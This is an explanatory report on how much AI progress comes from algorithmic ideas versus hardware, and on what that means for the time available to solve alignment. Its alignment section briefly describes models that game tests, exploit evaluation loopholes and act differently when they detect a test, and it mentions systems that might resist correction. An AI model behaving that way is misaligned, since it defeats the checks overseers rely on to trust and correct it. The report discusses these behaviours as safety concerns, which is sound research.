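# Algorithmic breakthroughs, hardware growth and the time available to solve AI alignment

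## Hardware, ideas and the time available for alignment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve when developers use more computing hardware and when researchers find better ways of using the hardware they have. Adding hardware is slow because chip factories, data centres and power supplies cost billions of dollars and take years to build. A new idea can spread faster, since a company can in principle try it on machines it already owns. Some researchers find this worrying for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They argue that if ideas drive progress, capability could rise so quickly that little time separates the first clear signs of trouble from serious harm.

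### How developers train and run a model

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the network does. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It repeatedly measures how far the network's output is from the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

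The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of this work. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model mostly practises predicting the next word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained to follow a user's wishes. In post-training, developers train the model to do this with chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People sometimes judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer instead.

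Running the finished model is called inference. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when given more computing power for those steps.

Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run a system. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. Bengio and colleagues report that one such run costs roughly $500 million in computing alone, and that projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. A company with a promising idea should therefore have many chips available,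 though other projects will be competing for them.

### What counts as an idea

Some ideas concern architecture, the structure of the network. Language researchers once relied on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Most leading models now use the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network weigh all parts of its input and pick out the relevant ones. Other ideas change only how the network learns, a recent example being reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

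Data is a third source of gains. Developers filter out junk, remove duplicates, adjust the mixture of subjects and generate artificial examples. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, using about 3% of the training compute. Because the large model has to be trained first, distillation is more useful for catching up with the best models than for surpassing them.

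Ideas can reduce the need for hardware, but they can also make it more valuable. Reasoning at run time was an idea of the second kind, which makes it awkward to classify. A model can do better by working longer on a problem, but only those with the chips to run the extra steps benefit.

Software progress covers all improvement that does not come from more or better hardware, including better algorithms, data and post-training. "Algorithmic progress" refers more narrowly to better learning methods and excludes better data. Many writers use "algorithmic progress" to mean all software progress, which the Epoch AI essay calls a misnomer because better data may account for most of the gains.

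To measure software progress, researchers hold capability fixed and ask how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it. Alternatively they hold compute fixed and look at what it buys. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, does substantially better than its much older GPT-3 on a broad test of academic knowledge, with the same amount of training compute. This leads to a combined measure:

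effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained through software progress

If training compute grows fivefold in a year and software makes each calculation three times as productive, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The size of the software factor is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to six times a year, while the best guess in Epoch AI's essay is around ten, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. The formula also assumes that an idea is equally useful to small and large models, which is often false.

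### Alignment and the alignment window

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend, even in situations its training did not cover and when nobody is checking. This is hard to achieve because developers reward outputs rather than writing goals into the weights, and different dispositions can produce the same rewarded output. For example, a model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may learn to write correct programs, or it may learn to pass the tests with incorrect ones.

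Problems of this sort already occur. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In a weak system this behaviour is a nuisance, but it is also useful because researchers can reproduce it and test remedies. It might be catastrophic in a system that ran critical infrastructure or could resist correction.

The alignment window is the time between an alignment problem becoming visible enough to study and becoming able to cause severe harm. A crude calculation helps to see what determines its length. Let effective compute stand in for capability. Suppose a problem becomes visible at level V and dangerous at level H, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year. Then

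window in years = log(H/V) ÷ log(g)

If H is a thousand times V and g is ten, the window lasts three years. If g is thirty, it lasts about two. Suppose instead that g stays at ten but someone discovers, just as the problem becomes visible, a method that makes compute a hundred times as productive. Two years of progress then happen at once, and one year remains. The thousandfold gap is made up for illustration, and nobody knows the real gap for any serious problem. But the window clearly depends on the gap in capability, the ordinary speed of progress, and whether a large breakthrough arrives in between.

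### Two simplified worlds

In one scenario, AI capability rises with spending on chips. Whoever buys the most hardware has the best system, and the next level of ability requires another data centre. Outsiders can watch the construction sites and chip orders. The first system with a new ability strains its owner's budget, so the owner cannot run a million copies of it or train one ten times larger the following month. Alignment researchers get a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, at intervals that depend on how fast people can build the hardware.

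In the other world, insights limit AI capability. Chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, but AI systems remain bad at something essential, such as learning on the job. When a researcher works out how to do it, the chips are already in place, so the discoverer can scale the method up or run many copies almost immediately. Sandberg (2010), summarising joint work with Carl Shulman in *Why early singularities are softer*, therefore expected a late breakthrough in such a world to be sharp. Observers could not foresee it by watching new computing facilities being built, and the models that came before the insight may be a poor guide to those that follow.

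The actual world differs from both of these because ideas depend partly on hardware. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas, and some ideas, such as reasoning at run time, mainly benefit those with hardware to spare. For alignment, the important question is how closely the actual world resembles the second one during the years in which AI becomes dangerous.

### The argument in six premises

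Set out in full, the case for a short window runs as follows.

1. Much of the progress in AI comes from ideas.
2. An idea can deliver a large gain at once.
3. The hardware to exploit that idea already exists when the idea arrives.
4. Neither money nor testing delays its use for long.
5. Automated research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, speeds up ideas more than it speeds up hardware.
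6. Alignment problems become visible only shortly before they become consequential.

Therefore the alignment window is short, relative to the time that researchers need to understand the problems and fix them.

"Shortly before" in premise 6 has to refer to capability rather than time, because if it meant a few months, premise 6 would simply be the conclusion and the other five premises would be unnecessary. Premise 6 therefore claims that a system in which the problem shows is only a little weaker than one in which the problem is dangerous. The other premises then turn this small gap in capability into a short time. In this form, the conclusion depends heavily on premise 6. If problems showed up clearly in systems ten thousand times weaker than the dangerous ones, even very quick progress might leave years to work on them.

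The conclusion also assumes that the necessary hardware already exists and that developers adopt the new method quickly. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, argued that if software is the bottleneck, chips that can run AI at far more than human speed may already exist when the software is ready. If they don't, developers must wait for more hardware before they can make full use of the new method. And if a company must spend two years on trials and fund-raising before it can train a leading system with the method, alignment researchers regain those two years, provided that somebody can already study the problem in smaller versions.

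The argument also requires ideas to arrive quickly enough to matter, either as one enormous idea (premise 2) or as a rapid stream of modest ones from automated researchers (premise 5). Automation can be expected to speed up ideas more than hardware because software research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, which AI systems can do on existing machines, whereas even a perfect chip design still has to be manufactured. In the extreme case, better AI would produce better AI software on fixed hardware, in a feedback loop called a software intelligence explosion. Automated researchers could also work on alignment, so a short window might contain more alignment research than its length suggests.

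The claim that much progress comes from ideas strengthens the case but isn't essential to it. If the claim is true, another important idea is more likely and speeding up research is more valuable. But even in a field where hardware had accounted for nine-tenths of progress, researchers could still discover one transforming method. Software can also advance tenfold in a year without a single large gain, because a hundred separate improvements of about 2.3% each multiply to a factor of ten. Evidence of rapid software progress is therefore weak evidence for sudden jumps.

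An argument that depends on several premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If four necessary premises each had an 80% chance of being true and were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. The premises here are not independent, however. For example, abundant chips let a company run more tests in parallel, which shortens the delay before it can use a new method.

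### Fast, discontinuous and early

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims about AI: that progress will be fast, with capability rising steeply; that it will be discontinuous, with capability jumping well above the previous trend; and that powerful AI will arrive early, meaning soon, whatever path progress takes.

AI progress can be very fast without being discontinuous, as a long dispute between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, shows. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the dispute. Christiano expects gradual progress, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so his "slow" scenario would still be very fast by ordinary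 standards. It is gradual only in the sense that weaker versions of each transforming technology come first. Yudkowsky compares advanced AI to the atomic bomb, which had no slightly less destructive predecessor.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. One year it rises from 5 to 15, which results in a paper in a minor journal, but a later rise from 66 to 200 transforms society within a year. Almost everyone living through this would experience a jump, even though the growth is smooth.

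Speed and discontinuity cause different problems for alignment. If progress is fast but continuous, there is still a sequence of intermediate systems, though each may be the best available only briefly. Developers can test each one and perhaps use a model they trust to help supervise a slightly stronger successor. A jump skips the intermediate systems, so methods that depend on small steps fail, and developers must have whatever theory alignment requires ready beforehand, without trial and error on similar systems.

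Early arrival of dangerous systems would reduce the total time left for research, but it would not by itself shorten the window. If such systems arrived in 2028 after five years of visibly misbehaving predecessors, researchers would have had a longer window than if the systems arrived in 2045 after six months' warning.

As of late 2026, the early arrival of advanced AI looks much more likely than it did a few years ago. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal language in 30 hours. AI models are weaker at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in trials by the evaluation group METR, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations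 useful. Even so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

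## How much past progress came from ideas

According to premise 1, much of the progress in AI comes from ideas. Testing this takes a common unit for ideas and hardware. The usual one is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an innovation. If an old method needs an amount of compute C_old to reach some level of performance, and a new method reaches the same level with C_new, then

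compute-equivalent gain = C_old ÷ C_new

Suppose a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score with last year's software and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP with this year's. The compute-equivalent gain is four, so software progress is fourfold per year.

Researchers measured such gains well before language models became important. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that in areas such as chess programs, logic solvers and the factoring of large numbers, better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI rebuilt a series of image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributed roughly as much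 of that field's improvement to algorithms as to compute.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method is to fix a level of capability and track how much compute developers need to reach it over time. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied this method to models released between 2023 and 2025, measuring capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, Scher found the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less compute than any before, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median estimate was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted towards levels with better data was about 60. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models outperformed a Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute.

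The other way is to write down an equation that links performance, compute and time, and fit it to the whole record at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted one to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, the error a model makes when it predicts the next word of standard test texts. Loss falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the network and its training text:

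L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the amount of text and E the error that no model can remove, while A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each weight and each word of text becomes more productive at a steady exponential rate, and looked for the rates that best matched the data. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, so it falls by a factor of a little under three each year. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, and the published version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

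A single test text is a narrow measure, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare models that nobody had run on the same test. They assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta built several sizes of each generation in the same way. On average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the yearly rise by k and taking the exponential converts it into compute, which gives about six times a year.

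Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to METR's "time horizon", the time humans need for software tasks that a model completes with 50% success. They estimated how much the horizon lengthens when only training compute grows, and attributed the rest of its historical growth to software.

Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed all of this in the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI and reached the best guess mentioned earlier, which was ten.

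| Source | Basis | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model, loss on test texts | about 3 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Scher | Fixed capability, plus judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model, 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model, time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) |
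| Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The rate of algorithmic progress is hard to estimate, partly because data is scarce. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and with so few models to compare, one unusual pair can produce an absurd rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a monthly trend, that difference would imply a gain of 240 million times a year. Scher's own slopes range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, depending on the capability level.

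The choice of method matters even when the data stay the same. When Ho and colleagues (2025) tracked compute at fixed capability, as Scher did, they got a median of 10 times a year and a range of 2 to 400. A plain regression on compute and release date gave 20. Estimating k from all models at once, instead of from the Llama models, gave 3.5. Even within their main method, estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20. A modest change in k changes the result so much because, if extra compute buys little capability, software must account for more of the progress, and matching its contribution takes a huge amount of compute.

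Laboratories also differ in how good their software is at a given date, but the 2024 model treats them as equal. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can bias the result. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some gains from better methods to data and underestimates software progress. If better methods let laboratories use less data, the fit overestimates progress. As a rough check, Whitfill compared values of β, the exponent for training text, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments and about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Taken at face value, the gap means that Ho and colleagues overstated the logarithmic growth rate about ninefold, so a threefold yearly gain would become about 1.13-fold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values could differ for many other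 reasons, but Anson Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating.

The 2024 study also excludes post-training, and the later ones capture it only partly because companies publish so little about it. Its contribution could be large, since the Epoch AI essay estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But these models also use more compute at run time, so comparing training compute alone overstates the gain. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark study, made this objection to Scher's figures and added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to popular benchmarks. Shah still agreed that three times a year was too low for what Scher was measuring, and forecast that the compute needed would fall about 13-fold over the following year.

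Some evidence suggests that tuning is a minor problem. Ho and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks on which major developers report their own scores with benchmarks on which they don't. Models looked more capable on the reported ones, but only by the equivalent of two or three months' progress, and the difference could have been due to chance. That test can't detect tuning that affects all benchmarks alike, such as a general emphasis on exam-style questions over messy practical work.

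Finally, Scher set out to measure catch-up, the speed at which developers learn to reproduce an existing capability cheaply. Unlike leaders, followers know the goal is attainable and can use distillation. Catch-up rates help estimate how quickly a dangerous capability might spread, but the alignment window depends more on progress at the frontier, where the capability first appears. Frontier progress may well be slower than catch-up.

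### Better algorithms or better data

If software becomes ten times as efficient each year, it should have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. That would be odd, because the two networks have broadly similar designs.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, explains the puzzle by improvements in training data. In Millidge's experience, few recent changes to algorithms have had a massive effect. The main exception is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and even that needs good sets of problems. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often artificial text, aimed at the tasks they care about. They have also spent heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

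*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares the effect of changing a model's design with the effect of changing its training text. The design changed from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The old text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion word fragments from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The new text came from UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection with much more sophisticated filtering. On a naive reading, according to the essay, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, but it cautions against taking the result so simply.

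How well data can explain an estimate depends on how researchers measured performance. Better training text helps a model answer questions about science or history, but does much less to lower its loss on a fixed set of old articles. Better data is therefore a good candidate for explaining the high rates on benchmarks, but a weaker one for the 2024 estimate. However, Ho and colleagues (2024) say their method cannot separate better data from better use of data.

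*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) disputes the high rates on different grounds. Byrnes, an alignment researcher with no experience of training language models, accepts that the transformer and the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction were important changes to the core algorithms. In the latter, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used. Byrnes thinks all other changes have improved core algorithms less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The largest is "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, which Byrnes estimates gave a gain of two to three times. Five smaller changes together add less than 1.5 times, and Byrnes allows another factor of two for tricks that nobody has measured properly.

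Byrnes relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments trace most of the measured gain to a few innovations that become more valuable as training runs grow. One reader of Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen newer techniques that the experiments leave out, including a training method called Muon that may be worth a factor of two by itself. Byrnes had originally guessed three to five times and raised the figure to ten after such comments, so the ceiling isn't firm. It also covers only part of software progress, because Byrnes counts reasoning, reinforcement learning and the handling of long texts separately, though he considers them important.

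Data and algorithms are hard to separate. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test using roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader who pointed this out credited better methods, while Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about twenty times as much text from books. The result is consistent with both explanations. Artificial data makes this harder, because a program that learns by playing against itself generates its own training data, whose quality depends on the algorithm.

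### Amodei's figure of four times a year

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that software progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes finds this implausible because Amodei had been working on transformer-based language models for about seven years, and progress at that rate would have compounded to roughly 16,000-fold over that time.

Byrnes suspects that some improvements are counted twice. For example, a company might run its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, then buy many more and find that the extra traffic between chips cuts the figure to 40%. If its engineers got the figure back to 60%, the company would see this as a software gain of 1.5 times. But it would only be using its larger stock of chips as well as it used the smaller one, so multiplying the software gain by the growth in compute would count the same improvement twice. This fits published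 figures, which show that large training runs between 2019 and 2025 achieved between 30% and 55% of peak speed, with no steady upward trend.

However, Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, and had put the 2020 rate at about 1.7 times a year. If the rate was 1.7 until 2020 and then climbed steadily to four by 2025, the total improvement over seven years would be only about 330-fold. Byrnes answers that Amodei also mentions occasional tenfold improvements on top of frequent smaller ones, which should multiply to at least 3,000-fold. The objection therefore works against projecting four times a year back to 2018, but is weaker against that figure as an estimate for 2025, when companies were spending far more on research.

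### From GPT-2 to nanochat

The well-documented case of GPT-2 lets us put rough numbers on the different sources of progress. In 2019 OpenAI trained the model on 32 of Google's chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the time's price of $8 per chip per hour. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight modern Nvidia chips, for about $73. The cost has fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or by half every nine months.

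Byrnes suggests the following split. The factors multiply, so the last column gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimisation for particular machines | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Only the hardware figure is based on a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in calculations per dollar. The other figures are Byrnes's guess at a plausible division. His reasoning for the data figure is that OpenAI took GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit, while Karpathy used a carefully selected collection of educational material.

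Software alone made the result about 100 times cheaper, or 1.9 times cheaper per year, which is far below ten. But nanochat is tiny by current standards, so it benefits little from methods that help mainly in large training runs, and it doesn't measure the recent gains from reasoning.

### The share that belongs to ideas

We can convert these yearly rates into shares of progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better software multiplies the value of that compute by s each year, software accounts for log(s) ÷ (log(s) + log(5)) of the growth in effective compute. The share is 41% if s is 3 and 59% if s is 10. Anson Ho's 80% interval for s, from 2 to 50, gives shares from 30% to 71%.

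Two other calculations give software a similar share or a slightly lower one. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that between 2014 and 2023 software improvements were equivalent to multiplying compute by 22,000, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore contributed about two-fifths of the total. When they divided up the improvement in the models' predictions instead, they attributed only 5% to 40% of it to algorithms. In the 2025 benchmark study, frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year, of which software alone would have delivered about 0.3.

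If Whitfill's rough correction were right, the 2024 rate would fall to 1.13 times a year and software's share to about 7%. Such a low figure is hard to reconcile with recent models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scores higher on the 2025 capability scale, by about a year's worth of average progress. Some of that gain comes from extra computation at run time, but OpenAI first had to find out how to train a model to use it.

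Premise 1 is probably true if "ideas" means software progress as a whole. It is much less certain if "ideas" means new learning methods, which the argument for a short window is mostly about. Data may account for as much of the gain as algorithms or more, and a company needs more than an insight to get good data. It has to hire experts, commission problems and check the answers, which takes money and months. Filtering data and generating artificial data fit the argument better, because a company can do both on the chips it already owns.

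## Ideas that pay off only with more computing power

The formula for effective compute works only if ideas are equally useful at every scale, but some of the most important ideas save little compute in a small model and a great deal in a large one. Some apparent progress in ideas may therefore be the result of buying more chips.

On a graph of a model's loss against its training compute, with both axes logarithmic, loss falls along a roughly straight line. A better method produces another line to the left of the original, and the horizontal distance between the two shows how much less compute the method needs to reach the same loss. If the lines are parallel, the innovation is scale-independent, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for the largest. If the new line is steeper, the innovation is scale-dependent, and its compute-equivalent gain grows as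 training runs get larger.

The steepness of each line determines how fast the gain grows. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is the steepness. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one is then

gain = k × C^(1 − b_old/b_new)

where k is a constant and C is the compute the old method uses. If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is one and a half times the old one, the gain rises with the cube root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the new method's advantage ten times larger. With compute growing fivefold a year, software would then appear to improve about 1.7 times a year relative to the old method, even if nobody had a new idea.

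### The Transformer against the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran experiments to find out which pattern real innovations follow. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, a procedure called ablation. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The individual gains were modest. A newer way of representing word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a better way of keeping the network's internal signals in a stable range reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Different schedules for adjusting the speed of learning changed it by less than 5%.

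The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates for the four main changes between a 2017-style transformer and a modern one multiply to a gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain from all four together was only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

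They then trained families of networks on web text, with 1.6 to 29 million weights for the transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The modern and 2017-style transformers produced nearly parallel lines, while the LSTM's line was clearly shallower. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the transformer at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16.

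The benefit of the Chinchilla correction also depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger networks and increasing the amount of training text more slowly. The Chinchilla study found that network size and training text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change rather than measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct and worked out how much compute Kaplan's recipe would waste. The waste is small at the scales Kaplan tested and grows beyond them. It is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's recipe. The mistake came partly from experimenting on small models, which is a reason for caution about relying on such experiments.

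To estimate the total gain over time, Gundlach and colleagues extended these results using the historical growth in training compute, about fourfold a year for notable models. Some of the numbers changed considerably when they revised the paper in autumn 2026.

| Compute-equivalent gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, about 10^15 FLOP | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Transformer over LSTM, about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26 | 29 |
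| Transformer over LSTM, 2017 compute (extrapolated) | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to Kaplan-style transformer, 2023 compute (extrapolated) | 725 | 352 |
| Chinchilla correction, 2023 compute | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total, 2023 compute | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The total halved because the transformer's extrapolated advantage halved. The conference abstract still gives the older total. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes account for almost 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The revised total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, so much of that estimate remains unexplained.

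These figures all use the LSTM as the baseline, and a different baseline would give a very different rate. In the first version, a series of ever-larger transformers of a single design becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. Relative to a simpler transformer, the same series has a constant advantage, so its rate of progress is zero. No leading developer would now train an LSTM, so we can't infer from a high rate measured against LSTMs how much new ideas are adding to current models.

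### What if compute had stood still?

The same ideas would have achieved much less without the growth in hardware, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its figures are based on the first version of the paper. With the historical growth in computing power, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. It would have risen only about 155-fold if every training run had been held at 10^18 FLOP.

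A 21,400-fold gain over 96 months is about 14.4 doublings, or one roughly every seven months. A 155-fold gain over the same period is 7.3 doublings, or one every 13 months. Holding compute fixed therefore roughly halves the pace of progress, and after eight years it leaves software about 140 times less efficient than it would have been. Even the slower pace comes almost entirely from one invention, the transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

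The figure of 155 is uncertain. The first version of the paper mentions a gain of only about 20 times at 10^18 FLOP, while the revised version gives that gain at 10^16 FLOP. The calculation may also underestimate progress in a world with fixed compute, because it counts only ideas that people found while compute was growing. Researchers whose compute budgets never grew would presumably have looked harder for methods that suited small runs.

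### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and the projection for 2023 is at about 10^22. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, because the strength of scale-dependence could itself vary with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their total was to their assumptions, one test gave a range of 485 to 35,860 and another gave 17 to 2.16 million.

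The finding that transformers gain on LSTMs as compute grows is much better supported than any of these totals. An earlier study of speech models also found steeper improvement for transformers. Other researchers estimate the transformer's advantage at 2017 compute levels at 20 to 60 times, somewhat below the 77 that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate but of the same order. The comparison may still be unfair to LSTMs, because the field took years to learn how to scale transformers properly and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap.

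The experiments also leave out much of what has driven recent progress. They measure loss rather than useful ability, exclude post-training, and rely on other people's estimates for data. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more likely explanation for that than scale-dependent methods, because the gains from those methods grow with larger runs.

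### Ideas that fail in small experiments

Some innovations may even do harm at small scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classified major innovations in language models as "compute-dependent" or "compute-independent". From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, both of which they considered compute-dependent. The estimated gains were about 1.7 times each for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, which they considered compute-independent.

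They also trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights. In the smaller network, two supposedly compute-dependent changes to the attention mechanism made training less efficient, with compute-equivalent gains of 0.67 and 0.52. In the larger network the gains rose to 0.93 and 0.96, just below the break-even value of 1. This fits the theory, but the larger network was only about twice the size of the smaller, and neither change improved training efficiency in either network. The combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent methods also varied with network size, falling from 3.5 in the smaller network to 1.8 in the larger.

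Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. If so, a laboratory needs a lot of compute even to find out which ideas are useful, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to make rapid progress.

Tom Davidson, who has written about software-driven acceleration, replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and noted that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer laboratories could afford frontier runs. Josephson agreed this was a fair point but answered that the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading laboratory's small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects, while independent researchers have nothing comparable.

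The LSTM experiments give Davidson some support. They showed the transformer's steeper line with less than 10^18 FLOP, which one modern AI chip can perform in about an hour. In principle, a researcher could spot such an idea with little compute by running a new method at several small scales and looking at the slope rather than at a single result. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which architecture had won. Someone choosing among hundreds of candidates would also find many false leads. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

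### Mixture of experts and reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, a figure they took from earlier comparisons. That is probably too low for large models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to compare the design with ordinary "dense" networks, which use all their weights for every word. They found that its advantage grows as a power of training compute, and also grows as the network uses a smaller fraction of its experts at a time.

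Their formula predicted that, at 10^22 FLOP, a mixture-of-experts network that activates 3.1% of its experts would be more than seven times as compute-efficient as a dense one. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts network with 17.5 billion weights, 0.85 billion of them active for any one word fragment, and compared it with a dense network of 6.1 billion weights. After both had trained on the same trillion word fragments, the mixture-of-experts network had slightly lower loss and had used less than a seventh of the compute.

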